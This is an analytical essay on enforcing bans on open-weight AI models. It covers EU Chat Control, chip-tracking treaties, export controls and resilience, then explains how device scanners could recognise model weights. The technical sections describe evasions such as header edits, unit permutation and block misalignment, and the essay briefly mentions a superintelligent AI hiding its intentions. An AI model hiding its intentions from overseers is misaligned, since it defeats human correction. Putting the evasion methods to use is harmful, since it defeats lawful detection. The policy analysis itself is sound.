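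Howard was writing about training models, but his conclusion about surveillance fits the search for copies better. Training a leading model still takes enormous computing power, so a government can do a great deal by watching data centres, whereas copies need only storage. An unenforced ban would leave plenty of private copies in circulation. The more of them scanning removed, the more it would concentrate access in the laboratories and government agencies that the law exempted.

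The strength of this objection depends on which models are banned. Taking away an image generator built to produce child abuse material doesn't shift political power towards anyone. Power could shift if a law took away every open-weight model that can hack or automate research, as the Sanders–Casar bill might, but still let companies and governments use such models. The bill largely tries to prevent that use as well.

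Howard proposes openness instead. He argues that most people are not malicious and that society is safer when many experts can use the best models to find threats and defend against them. He would regulate harmful uses and protect sensitive equipment. For example, if someone could use a benchtop DNA printer to make a dangerous pathogen, he would secure all the DNA printers, which he thinks would be a smaller and less invasive job than restricting all the world's computers.

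The obvious objection is Bostrom's point that a few people want mass destruction. Howard's answer is strongest for cyberattacks, where defenders can use the same model to find and repair flaws. It is weakest for pathogens, but even there, his suggestion about DNA printers resembles Bostrom's preference for controlling a few suppliers first.

### Chat Control, 2022 to 2026

The European Union has argued over mass scanning for more than four years. In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a regulation against child sexual abuse, which opponents call Chat Control. The proposal would have let authorities order online services to search for abuse material, including in end-to-end encrypted messages, which would have meant scanning messages on people's devices. According to Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, the European Parliament rejected that part of the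 plan, and the member states eventually did too.

Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, both rejected compulsory scanning of all users but proposed different alternatives. In 2023 Parliament asked for time-limited detection orders, approved by a judicial authority and used as a last resort. In November 2025 the Council dropped compulsory orders and proposed letting companies scan voluntarily, as eucrim's *CSAM Regulation* explains. Meister (2026), in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*, describes the dispute as whether services may voluntarily scan all their users or must scan suspicious ones. Parliament's plan has the state decide whom to search and give a reason, while the Council's lets a company search everyone without giving one.

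In March 2026 the European Parliament refused, by 311 votes to 228, to extend the temporary legal basis for voluntary scanning, which lapsed after 3 April. The EU restored it in July with a new interim regulation that runs until 3 April 2028. Rudl describes how Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, manoeuvred to get the measure through. anoni.net's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026) notes that the interim rules expressly exclude end-to-end encrypted communications. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and the social network Yubo scan under these arrangements.

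Encryption seemed for a while to be settled in the permanent law as well. By June, leaked documents showed that the Commission, the Council and Parliament had provisionally agreed to exclude encrypted content. France later presented this as a concession by the member states. The remaining dispute was over unencrypted messages, and a sixth round of three-way talks on 29 September did not resolve it. *Chat Control 2* (Alexandersson, 2026) summarises a Council note from that autumn in which the Irish presidency said it had no mandate to accept Parliament's targeted orders for private messages.

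According to a German diplomatic cable of 18 November, at least nine governments supported voluntary scanning for known abuse images, new images not yet in any database, and grooming. Several others supported scanning for known and new images but not grooming, and a few supported it only for known images. Each step beyond known images requires software to make harder judgements about more people's private messages. A search for model weights could expand similarly, from exact copies of listed models to altered copies, and then to any unfamiliar model that seemed dangerous.

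At the end of November, it again became uncertain whether encrypted messages would stay excluded from scanning. Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, reports on a leaked Irish proposal to delete the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could let companies scan messages on people's devices before encryption. Its president added that mass surveillance without suspicion remains incompatible with the rule of law even when companies do it voluntarily.

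By 1 December, 594 scientists from 34 countries had signed an open letter, *Concerns of scientists and researchers Regarding the Proposed Detection Measures* (2026), urging the EU to reject indiscriminate scanning. They argue that the detection software is unreliable and that scanning devices would undermine encryption, invite misuse, and discourage people from communicating freely. They support Parliament's demand that all searches target suspects identified by a judicial authority. Child-protection groups disagree. A coalition quoted by anoni.net wants a permanent legal basis for voluntary detection of every form of abuse, including grooming. The Internet Watch Foundation maintains that matching known images protects privacy and already works.

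The European record gives Abelson and colleagues only partial support. They feared that a scanner, once built, would be hard to resist, yet lawmakers have so far stopped compulsory device scanning before anyone built it. But a safeguard that all three institutions had provisionally accepted was open to renegotiation within six months, and a promise to scan only for catastrophic AI models could be renegotiated in the same way. None of the EU proposals concerns model weights, and even the original plan dealt with what people send or upload through online services. Searching files that never leave a computer would go further than anything the EU has seriously considered.

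The member states' ambassadors met on 2 December to discuss their position. Reuter's report from that afternoon gives no outcome and describes a deal at the final round of talks, planned for 8 December, as far from certain. If the talks fail, the interim rules, which exempt encrypted messages, stay in force until April 2028.

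## The case for controlling chips and companies and searching only suspects

Some of the people who most fear advanced AI oppose monitoring people's own computers. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, believe that AI much smarter than humans could wipe out humanity. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they drafted a treaty for a worldwide halt that might last decades, yet they reject such monitoring on moral as well as practical grounds.

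### A treaty that counts chips

The draft treaty would prohibit training a model with more than 10^24 operations, a tenth of the level at which the Sanders–Casar bill would pause development. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need inspectors' approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted.

Governments would enforce these limits by tracking chips. The treaty measures computing power in H100s, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia. Any linked group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors could visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and very few individuals own that many. A cluster of that size would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. The owner of a small cluster could therefore train a modest model unobserved but would struggle to train a prohibited one.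 Governments would also make "reasonable efforts" to notice people assembling larger clusters from loose chips, without registering every chip.

Published weights would stay in circulation under the draft treaty. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had already been trained above the 10^24 limit by mid-2025. Developers had openly released many of these, so the draft's commentary concludes that it is "not feasible to prevent people from using them". The treaty would restrict only large modifications, capping further training of an older model at 10^23 operations, and removing a model's safeguards takes far less training than that.

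The limit on chips also does little to stop people from running a large model. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold Reflection AI's Beam uncompressed. The compressed version would fit on four H100s, which would have cost about $125,000 at the 2025 price. A small criminal group could run it without owning enough chips to attract an inspection. Scher and colleagues accepted this gap because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to help much in creating superintelligence. That judgement has dated quickly. By September 2026, the sponsors of the Sanders–Casar bill were saying that existing models could automate AI research.

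The treaty would also restrict research, partly to avoid having to monitor home computers. Because training methods have been improving, reaching a given level of ability has taken about a third as much computation each year as the year before. If that continued, the largest cluster allowed to go unmonitored would have to shrink at the same rate, from 16 H100s to one in about two and a half years, and ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor those computers, and write that it is "certainly not morally desirable to do so".

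This plan depends on acting early. Scher and colleagues concede that once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments would have to control how models are run as well as how they are trained, which would require "more invasive measures". If the weights of such a model were already public, the moral objection to searching home computers would remain, but the treaty's chip limits would no longer be an adequate alternative.

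### Warrants for suspects and monitoring for specialists

A ban on research is harder to check than a limit on chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 methods governments could use. Some would uncover secret projects or monitor organisations that declare themselves high-risk. Others would check what known chips are doing or stop dangerous models and know-how from spreading. None involves scanning the general population's devices.

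One method is an international warrant to search "properties, files, and computers". Scher expects it to work because researchers benefit from recording their ideas and experiments, which leaves evidence. An international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, might approve each search, to stop governments from protecting their own laboratories or using inspections to harass foreign ones. Scher ranks warrants fifth of the eight methods for dealing with secret projects, below whistleblowers, intelligence gathering and interviews. The ranking is based on an informal weighing of benefits against drawbacks, including harm to privacy.

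Another method is monitoring software on the work devices of high-risk organisations and researchers. Many companies already run such software to stop employees leaking data, but oversight by outside inspectors would be new. A stricter version would make researchers work in secure rooms without their personal phones. Monitoring software is also a form of device scanning, and it could reveal much more about a person than a check for banned files. But it would apply only to work devices, and Scher estimates that there are tens of thousands of relevant researchers worldwide.

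Scher warns that, without adequate safeguards, bad actors could misuse some of these methods for political repression, the suppression of legitimate research and "surveillance overreach". Whistleblowing carries little of this risk, but other methods would need extremely careful implementation. A government could stretch the label "high-risk researcher" to cover critics or ordinary programmers. Still, expanding a targeted system takes more effort than adding an entry to a scanner's list, because officials have to install software on each new person's machine or persuade a judge to issue another warrant.

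The catalogue is less useful for finding private copies of a banned model. A secret research project needs staff, chips and records, and any of the staff might report it, whereas someone who keeps a file on a drive may have told nobody. Scher acknowledges that AI systems are much harder to detect than human researchers, especially small models that run on consumer hardware. A warrant would help only once the police had some other reason to suspect the owner, such as a threat, a tip-off or a suspicious purchase.

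### Export controls and a ban on company use

A government has much more control over a model that the developer runs as a service. Khawam, who according to Just Security spent more than a decade as a US State Department lawyer, gives an example from June 2026. The Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, including those inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers.

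Nobody can disable a published model in this way, so Khawam would apply export controls at chokepoints, stages that many users must pass through and a government can regulate. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* describes how American controls have already expanded beyond chips and chip-making equipment to include computing power that foreigners rent remotely. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* likewise puts more weight on cloud services and identity systems than on denying access to hardware.

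Controls on chips and companies would affect people who need to rent or import computing power to run a banned model. For example, a cloud company could verify a customer's identity before renting out a large cluster, without looking at anything on the customer's own computer. The controls would not affect someone whose laptop was already powerful enough to run the model.

Critics doubt that export controls have achieved much even against China. A July 2026 article in Lawfare calls the chip controls "a cautionary tale, not a template". On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models grew from less than 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 to roughly 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. Schiffer (2026), in *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, argues that export controls can no longer determine which country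 leads in AI. Chip controls might still hinder a small group with little money even if they fail to hold back China, but the OpenRouter figures show that they did not stop capable open-weight models from spreading.

A government could also bar companies from using any model it had not approved and leave private copies alone. The two procurement measures before Congress would impose a similar rule on federal agencies. Companies are easier to police than individuals because they keep records, undergo audits and employ people who might report a breach. The ban would also shrink the market for unapproved models without requiring home searches. MacCarthy expects a wider ban to have the same effect on the market.

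Scher's catalogue contains a technical version of this rule, in which monitored chips would run only approved models. Scher ranks it last among the five methods for checking chips. Proving which model a chip is running is difficult, and similar locks on films and music have a poor record.

Amodei's objection that bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate businesses applies directly to a ban on company use. Such a ban might have stopped Hugging Face from investigating its intrusion, while a criminal at home could have kept using the same model. The ban makes more sense when ordinary business use is the danger, for instance if a foreign model might insert hidden flaws into software a power company writes with it.

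### Making society harder to harm

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect highly capable models to remain widely available whatever governments do. They therefore want resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, to become central to AI policy. Narayanan and Kapoor had already proposed this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet.

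Kapoor and Narayanan make the argument most fully in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026). Controls on nuclear weapons were at least partly enforceable because the weapons need enriched uranium. AI has no equivalent material, and rivals can match the leading models within months. The two researchers call a policy of preventing the spread of AI "brittle" and expect it to require ever stricter controls, including restrictions on open-weight models. They ask the policy's supporters to specify in advance where they would stop.

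Scanning private storage would go further in that direction. It would meet two of their three criteria for an extraordinary intervention, since it would act on harm that had not yet happened and burden people not responsible for it. It would meet the third only if a government bypassed the normal democratic process to introduce it.

Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is computer security. For years, anyone has been able to download programs that find software flaws on a scale no human could match. Attackers and defenders could both use them, but defenders had better access to the systems they were testing. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to fund similar work with AI for schools, hospitals and power grids, which often cannot afford it. Against biological attacks, they recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking dangerous materials and asking trusted experts to look for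 gaps by trying to make dangerous compounds with AI. These defences have a large advantage over a scanner because they work whether the attacker uses a hidden copy of a model, a permitted model or no AI at all.

Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier changes in computer security were painful and that the US government is bad at the coordinated, long-term work that resilience requires. Scher and colleagues object that some attacks, perhaps including those with biological weapons, may always be much cheaper than the defence against them. Even where defence eventually wins, attackers may be able to strike before it is ready. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* recommends both restricting access to capabilities that favour attackers and strengthening cyber defences and public health. It adds that resilience "should not excuse preventable upstream risks".

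A more radical disagreement is about the pace of progress. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within two to ten years AI will begin repeatedly improving itself, producing models so capable that current estimates of AI's limits will be useless. Defences designed around today's models might then fail, but searching for copies of those models would be just as inadequate, because the danger would come from much stronger ones.

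### Waiting for the first visible harm

The blogger Scott Alexander doubts that open weights can last but does not want to campaign for a ban yet. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), he argues that the public resents the cost of preparing for a disaster, then demands action, often too much, after the first one happens. In his view, people who worry about AI would waste their political influence by demanding a ban now. He would press for early action only when waiting for the first disaster would leave it too late to act. He thinks a takeover by superintelligent AI is such a case, because a sufficiently clever system would hide its intentions until it was ready.

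Alexander expects human misuse to give more warning. He thinks hackers would do billions of dollars of damage long before they could bring down the internet. The median attack in Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism by non-state groups killed nobody, and he reasons that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. He thinks the government would panic and ban everything if an AI-assisted anthrax mailing killed two people.

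Alexander himself gives the strongest counterargument. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI improves so quickly, that there might be no attempted attacks while AI offers only modest help, and the first attempt could then be a catastrophe. He replies that AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking alone would get people's attention.

Events have not followed his prediction closely so far. By August 2026, Tech Against Terrorism had linked far more than two deaths to AI-assisted plots, yet by mid-October the US government had still not banned Chinese open-weight models. AI may have contributed little to many of those deaths, so they are an imperfect test of the prediction. But they suggest that the warning may have to be much more dramatic than two deaths.

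Waiting also lets more people download the model. A government that imposed a ban after an attack would face more copies and a frightened public, and that is when it would be most likely to order mass scanning. Someone who accepts Alexander's account of panic therefore has a reason to pass legal limits on scanning before an attack, even if the ban itself can wait.

### The people who already have a copy

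The main objection to all these proposals is that they do not remove existing copies. Suppose a government bans a published model that can guide someone through making a pandemic virus. The treaty's chip limits would still allow people to run it on small clusters, and a ban on company use would not apply to individuals. Police could search suspects, but the careful people Bostrom's argument is about might do nothing suspicious until it was too late.

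One reply is that a stored copy can do nothing until someone runs it, and most people would have to rent or buy the hardware to run a very large model. This is a good reason to watch hardware sellers and cloud companies when the model is the size of Beam, but not when it is small enough to run on a laptop.

Supporters of targeted enforcement can also rely on controls over materials, which Bostrom would try first. DNA screening or an alert supplier might reveal a plan without anyone searching a computer. Those checks would have to be very reliable to stop a determined attacker, but a scanner would miss weights that the same attacker kept on a disconnected drive. The case for scanning therefore depends on the less careful people it would catch and how much danger they add.

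Existing copies may also become less dangerous with time. Alexander estimates that the best closed models are about six months ahead of the best open ones, which gives defenders some time to prepare. They could use newer models to find and fix software flaws that an old one might exploit, but Amodei warns that defence is much slower in biology.

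## What a scanner must read to recognise a model

A scanner that looks only for exact copies of a banned model can leave most of a person's files unopened. To catch altered copies, it has to open every AI model on the device, including legal ones, and examine the numbers inside.

### Finding the model files

Either kind of scan can start by listing the device's files. The operating system keeps a directory of their names, sizes and dates, so the scanner can do this in seconds or minutes without opening any of them. An ordinary program can list the files of the person who runs it, but it needs administrator rights to list those in other people's accounts on the same computer. On an iPhone, one app cannot see another app's files, so Apple would have to build the scanner into the operating system.

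File and folder names alone can reveal a lot about someone. A folder called "divorce" or "biopsy results" shows what the documents are about even if nobody reads them, so a careful designer would have the scanner use the list of names on the device and then delete it.

The scanner then picks out the files that contain model weights. Most open-weight language models come in one of two formats. Safetensors, which Hugging Face developed, starts with eight bytes that give the length of a text header. The header lists every table of numbers in the model, with its name, dimensions and position in the file. GGUF, the usual format for compressed models that people run at home, starts with the letters "GGUF" and a version number, followed by a similar list and often the model's name. A scanner can recognise both formats from the start of the file, even if the owner has renamed it to look like a video.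 The scanner needs permission to open files, but it reads very little of each one.

A header shows the number and size of a model's layers. That narrows the search to a family of models, but unrelated models often share a design. An owner can also easily change the name in the header. The headers of lawful models can contain private information. The kohya scripts, which many hobbyists use to train image models, write the names of the training folders and a count of the caption tags into the header. If someone has trained a model on photographs of a relative, the header may include the relative's name.

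### Matching an exact copy

Software has to read a whole file to compute its cryptographic hash, but it does not have to hash every file. An exact copy of a model is the same size in bytes as the original, so a scanner with a list of prohibited models' file sizes and hashes can compare sizes first and hash only the files whose size matches. Most computers would have few such files or none. Hugging Face publishes the size and hash of each large file it hosts, so an authority could compile the list without running the models. Ollama, a popular program for running models at home, names its model files after their hashes, so a scanner could find them from the directory listing alone.

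Reading everything takes much longer. An older solid-state drive reads about 500 megabytes a second, so a full 1-terabyte drive takes about 33 minutes. A newer drive that reads 5 gigabytes a second takes just over 3 minutes.

| What the scanner reads | Amount | At 500 MB a second | At 5 GB a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A full 1-terabyte drive | 1,000 GB | 33 minutes | 3 minutes 20 seconds |
| Reflection AI's Beam, compressed | 250 GB | 8 minutes 20 seconds | 50 seconds |
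| A small compressed model | 2 GB | 4 seconds | 0.4 seconds |

These times cover only reading the data. On a fast drive, computing the hashes may take longer than reading it, and the owner will want to use the computer during the scan.

After the first scan, the scanner would need to check only new and changed files. But each time the authorities added a model to the list, it would have to read the old files again. It could avoid this by storing the hash of every file it had read, but those hashes would be a sensitive record. Anyone with a copy of a document could compute its hash and use the record to find out who else has one, even though nobody can reconstruct a document from its hash.

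The hashes should stay on the device, and the scanner should send a report only when it finds a match. The report would have to identify the matching model and either the device or its owner.

### Recognising an altered copy

Adding even one space to a safetensors header prevents an exact match, and the model still works as before. The authorities could list the most popular altered versions, since people share many of them on public sites, but not the ones people make at home.

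One common kind of fine-tuning is easier to catch because it leaves the original model file unchanged, so the file's hash still matches. People save their changes in a small separate file, called an adapter, and load it together with the original model.

A scanner could also use the header to locate each table of numbers and hash the tables separately. This would catch a copy with an edited header, or one in which fine-tuning had left some tables unchanged. It would still miss a quantised copy, because quantisation changes most of the tables.

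To recognise a quantised copy that isn't on the list, the scanner has to compare the models' parameters. A common measure is cosine similarity, Σaᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²), where aᵢ and bᵢ are the corresponding parameters of the two models. Identical models score 1, and models that developers trained separately usually score close to 0. Boyi Zeng and colleagues, who proposed a fingerprinting method called HuRef in 2023, found that a finished language model still scores close to 1 against the original after further training. A quantised copy also scores close to 1 once the scanner has converted its compressed numbers back to approximate values.

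A scanner would not need to read every parameter to recognise a model. If it compared 10,000 parameters from each of two unrelated models, the similarity score would usually be within about 0.02 of zero. At two bytes each, 10,000 parameters take up only 20 kilobytes. An authority could safely send a sample of this size from a prohibited model to every device, because nobody could run the model with it.

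However, the shortcut works only if the parameters are in the same order. An owner can rearrange the units within a layer, along with their connections to the next layer, without changing the model's outputs. The scanner would then compare the wrong numbers. Zeng and colleagues dealt with this by calculating quantities that stay the same after such a rearrangement, which requires reading whole tables of parameters.

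Approximate matching intrudes on lawful owners much more than exact hashing does. It would read the weights of every model on the device, perhaps including a company's unreleased product or a hospital's model trained on patient records. It would also sometimes match a lawful model to a banned one, especially if both were adapted from the same original. This is a serious problem for the British offence, which is aimed at people who adapt off-the-shelf image models, because the illegal version may have weights very close to those of the legal one.

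### Searching a drive by sampling

The police have a quicker way to search a whole drive for known files. *Fast contraband detection in large capacity disk drives* (Penrose, Buchanan and Macfarlane, 2015) describes a check that an officer could run on a suspect's own computer. Drives usually store data in 4,096-byte blocks. The method hashes every block of the known illegal files, then hashes a random sample of the drive's blocks and looks for matches.

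If illegal material fills a fraction f of the drive and the scanner reads n blocks at random, the chance of reading at least one illegal block is very nearly 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. Penrose and colleagues calculated that reading 200,000 blocks would give a 98 per cent chance of detecting 20 megabytes of images on a 1-terabyte disk.

Model weights are much bigger, so they are much easier to find this way. A 2-gigabyte model fills 0.2 per cent of a 1-terabyte drive, so reading about 2,300 blocks, or less than 10 megabytes, would give a 99 per cent chance of finding it. For the compressed version of Beam, which fills a quarter of the drive, 16 blocks would be enough.

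The list of block hashes has to fit in the computer's memory. Penrose and colleagues estimated that the Scottish police's collection of about 6 million images would produce 150 million hashes, which take up 2.4 gigabytes. They stored the hashes in a Bloom filter, a compact table that occasionally reports a match where there is none but never misses a hash that is on the list. An uncompressed one-terabyte model would produce about 244 million hashes, more than the Scottish collection would, while a small model would produce fewer than half a million.

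A Bloom filter is also easier to fool than a full list of hashes. Penrose and colleagues cite earlier researchers who decided not to distribute one because anyone who knows its contents can easily construct a file that falsely matches it. The police can keep their filter on their own equipment, but a compulsory scanner would put one on every device, so it would need to confirm each match with a full hash before reporting anyone.

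Sampling has a mixed effect on privacy. The scanner does not need file names, and it reads only a tiny part of the drive. But the scanner needs administrator rights to read the drive directly, and the fragments it reads come from all over it, including from files the owner has deleted.

The method also depends on exact matches between blocks. Penrose and colleagues mention that it can fail on some older disks because the stored data does not line up with the scanner's blocks. The owner of a banned model can cause the same failure deliberately by making the header slightly longer. This shifts all the parameters, so each block starts at a different point in them and none of the hashes match. The scanner would therefore easily find a model that someone had downloaded and forgotten, but would usually miss one whose owner had spent a minute disguising it.

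### The 15-second scan at the British border

The UK's Border Force can scan a traveller's phone or computer for known abuse images in about 15 seconds, according to the Home Office's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The software looks for files that are also in the Child Abuse Image Database, which holds millions of files from British police investigations. If it finds one, the officer receives an alert but does not see the image. The software does not detect abuse images that are missing from the database.

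Fifteen seconds is too short to read everything on a typical phone. Reading 128 gigabytes in that time would require a speed of 8.5 gigabytes a second, much faster than most phones can be read. The Home Office does not explain the method beyond saying that a scan is not a download.

Sampling is a likely explanation. The Edinburgh company Cyacomb grew out of the research at Napier, and DIGIT, a Scottish technology news site, reported that the Home Office's image database system already used its technology when the company was called Cyan Forensics. In a talk in Forensic Focus' *Cyacomb Examiner and Cyacomb Offender Manager Tools*, Cyacomb's Bruce Wilson says the company works with British counter-terrorism police and describes using its tools at ports and borders. That does not establish that Border Force uses the software.

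Wilson demonstrated the tool on two drives holding a total of 336 gigabytes, with about 50 megabytes of test images on each. It found the first match after six seconds and finished both drives in just under three minutes. The settings gave 99 per cent confidence of finding 20 megabytes of listed material. This was a sales demonstration on equipment the company had chosen, but the speed is consistent with the calculations by Penrose and colleagues. Phones are different because the tool reads them through the connection people use to transfer photos.

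Wilson also acknowledged that the tool would miss an image if someone had cropped it or added a filter. In March 2026, SecurityBrief UK reported that Cyacomb had added similarity matching, because messaging apps alter images as they send them, which changes their hashes. The new feature compares pictures, so it would not help find altered weights.

Border Force first tried its scans on people who consented, and more than 80 per cent of those asked agreed. Officers examined 44 devices, and 70 per cent of them, or about 31, yielded what the Home Office calls actionable intelligence. A third of that intelligence was relevant to child protection. The 70 per cent figure is high partly because officers already had some reason to suspect the people in the trials, so it can't be used to estimate how many ordinary travellers carry illegal material. The Home Office does not say how much of the intelligence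 came from matches with known images.

UK Parliament's *Explanatory Notes* (2025) to the bill report that large numbers of suspects refused to unlock their devices for a scan. Since the bill received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, officers with reasonable grounds to suspect that a device holds child sexual abuse images can require its owner to unlock it and allow a scan. Someone who refuses without reasonable cause risks arrest, seizure of the device and a full forensic download of its contents.

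The power covers only images, which section 84 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* defines as indecent photographs of children, realistic imitations of such photographs and, outside Scotland, other prohibited images. The definition does not cover the image generators that section 72 will ban, or general-purpose language models. Officers could find a banned generator indirectly, during the full download that follows a refusal or an arrest. Parliament would need to widen the definition before they could scan for one directly.

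Even with a wider definition, officers would struggle to show reasonable grounds. The *Explanatory Notes* suggest that an officer might become suspicious on finding children's toys and condoms in the luggage of someone returning from a country known for child abuse. It is hard to think of anything in a suitcase that would suggest its owner had a banned language model.

### Where to compare the files with the list

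A cloud company can make the comparison on its own servers. Abelson and colleagues describe how this works for abuse images. The company chooses a hashing method, and a child-protection organisation uses it to produce a list of hashes. The company compares each upload with the list and may send suspected matches to human reviewers.

Exact copies of model weights would be even easier to check for, because Google Drive and Dropbox already compute a hash of each file that users upload. The services could compare those hashes with the hashes of banned models without rereading the files. Customers would have no scanner to disable, and the companies would not gain access to any files they can't already read.

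The search would still go further than much of today's scanning. Abelson and colleagues note that technology companies mostly search material that customers share, and do not typically examine what only one account can see. A banned model might sit in a private backup for years without being shared, so finding it would require searching unshared files.

Server-side matching also stops working when the customer holds the only keys. In *Outside Looking In*, Kamara, Knodel and colleagues (2021) reviewed ways to detect illegal content on end-to-end encrypted services. They found that user reports and analysis of metadata, such as the volume and timing of messages, were the most likely to preserve privacy, while the other methods weakened the protection that encryption is meant to give. But user reports and metadata would not reliably reveal a stored model, because there is no unwilling recipient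 to report it and a very large encrypted upload could also be a collection of home videos.

The comparison can instead happen on the device, so that only the matches leave it. The owner then has to trust software that can access all their files, and has a copy of the list. For abuse images, that list needs protection. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) offers police a Cyacomb filter covering 2.2 million images, which matches files but cannot be used to recreate the pictures or find them online. A list of hashes for models that were once public would need less secrecy.

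Private set intersection is a way to compare two lists without revealing either one in full to the other side. In a simple version, the device and the server each scramble their own hashes with a secret number and send them to the other side, which scrambles them again. The order of scrambling doesn't affect the result, so a file on both lists ends up with the same code. The remaining codes reveal nothing about their files. The designer can choose which side can detect a match.

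This hides lawful files from the server and the list from the user, but the scanner on the device still has to read just as much. The method would be useful mainly for approximate matching, where an owner who had the list could keep altering a model until it no longer matched. With exact hashes, the owner already knows that any change will prevent a match.

### Apple's 2021 design

Apple's plan to scan iPhone photos, announced on 5 August 2021, was the most fully developed design of this kind. The phone would have computed a code called a NeuralHash for each photo before uploading it to iCloud. A resized or lightly edited copy would usually get the same code as the original. The phone would also have carried a scrambled list of codes for known abuse images. To prevent any one government from adding entries, Apple said it would use only images that child-protection organisations in at least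 two countries had supplied.

The phone would have attached an encrypted "safety voucher" to each photo, containing the photo's code and a low-resolution copy. The phone could not have told whether the photo matched. Apple's servers could have opened the vouchers only for matching photos, and only once an account reached a threshold, initially 30 matches. Each matching voucher would have carried one piece of a key, and Apple would have needed 30 pieces to rebuild it. Phones would also have sent dummy vouchers so that Apple could not count the real matches below the threshold. Once an account reached 30, a different hashing program would have checked the low-resolution copies, and then an employee would have looked at them before Apple reported anyone.

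Apple said the chance of wrongly flagging a given account would be less than one in a trillion per year. In its own test, NeuralHash produced three false matches among 100 million photos, but Apple set the threshold by assuming a much worse rate of one in a million. At that rate, a library of 100,000 innocent photos would have about a one in ten chance of producing a single false match, but virtually no chance of reaching the threshold of 30. This reasoning covers only accidental matches, not those that people create on purpose.

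Within two weeks somebody had done so. On 18 August a developer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar published a working copy of NeuralHash taken from the iPhone's software. Within hours the researcher Cory Cornelius posted a meaningless grey image that had the same code as a photograph of a dog. Brad Dwyer, of the computer-vision company Roboflow, then found two pairs of unrelated pictures with matching codes in ImageNet, a research collection of about 1.4 million images. That is a very low rate among roughly a trillion possible pairs, so the deliberate matches were more worrying. Apple replied that the published version of NeuralHash was not the final one and that its second check would catch such images.

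Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022, when it also announced optional end-to-end encryption for iCloud photos. In 2023 its privacy director, Erik Neuenschwander, told a child-safety group that scanning everyone's private iCloud storage would give data thieves new ways to attack and could lead to bulk surveillance.

Apple's threshold would be hard to reuse for models. People who collect abuse images often have a lot of them, so Apple could ignore the first 29 matches and still expect to find many offenders. Someone with a banned model may have only one file. A designer could instead set a threshold for parts of a model, such as 30 matching blocks before the scanner reports anything. This would prevent most accidental matches if the scanner used exact block hashes, but it would not help much with approximate matching, because a lawful model related to a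 banned one might resemble it in every part.

The final human check would also be hard to adapt to models. An employee can recognise an abuse image from a small copy, but nobody can recognise a model by looking at its parameters. To examine a suspected match properly, a reviewer might need the whole file. Uploading the compressed version of Beam over a home connection at 20 megabits a second would take about 28 hours. If the model turned out to be lawful, the reviewer would have a complete copy of someone's private property.

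### Tools that employers already use

Many companies already search their own computers for AI software, often because they worry that employees will install something insecure. In 2024 the American security company Tenable introduced AI Aware, which lists the AI programs, software libraries and browser plug-ins on an organisation's machines. It detects the programs that run models more directly than it detects the weights.

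Ordinary administration tools can find the weights too. With osquery, a free program that Facebook released in 2014, an administrator can search company laptops for files ending in ".gguf" and compute their hashes. If Ollama is running, other software on the same laptop can retrieve a list of the installed models from it, with their names, sizes and hashes.

Employers can also scan work devices for illegal material without staff seeing that material or any unrelated files. SecurityBrief UK describes an arrangement that gives the Internet Watch Foundation's member companies access to Cyacomb's scanner, which compares a device's contents with lists of known abuse images and returns only a red, amber or green result. A company could use the same kind of check to find exact copies of banned models if someone supplied a list of them.

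These tools show that an undisguised model is technically easy to find. They have the access they need because the employer owns the computer, controls the administrator account and can forbid staff to remove the software. On a home computer, the owner controls the administrator account and can decide whether to remove the software.

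## Whether encrypted disks and archives can be searched

The owner of an encrypted file has to unlock it to use it. A scanner's chance of finding an encrypted model therefore depends on who holds the key and whether the file is unlocked when the scan runs.

### Who can read the files, and when

Full-disk encryption, which iPhones and many laptops use by default, scrambles everything on a drive. Once the owner has signed in, the operating system decrypts data as programs read it, so a scanner running on the machine can read the files too. The encryption protects data on a computer that is lost or switched off, but it doesn't hide a banned model from device scanning.

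Encryption matters much more to police who seize a computer. In 2013 the FBI arrested Ross Ulbricht, who ran the online drug market Silk Road, in a San Francisco library. Two agents staged a quarrel to distract him while another grabbed his laptop, because closing it would have made the evidence unreadable. The sampling method that Penrose and colleagues described would also fail on a locked drive, since none of the encrypted blocks would match the list.

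An encrypted archive is a single file that holds other files and has its own password, so signing in to the computer does not open it. A scanner can read the archive's name, size and date, and often which program made it, but not the contents. The owner has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and a scanner could recognise them only if it checked while they were decrypted.

Only the user can read the files in end-to-end encrypted storage, but the provider still knows whose account it is, how much data it holds and when the user adds files.

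### Why encrypted weights look like random data

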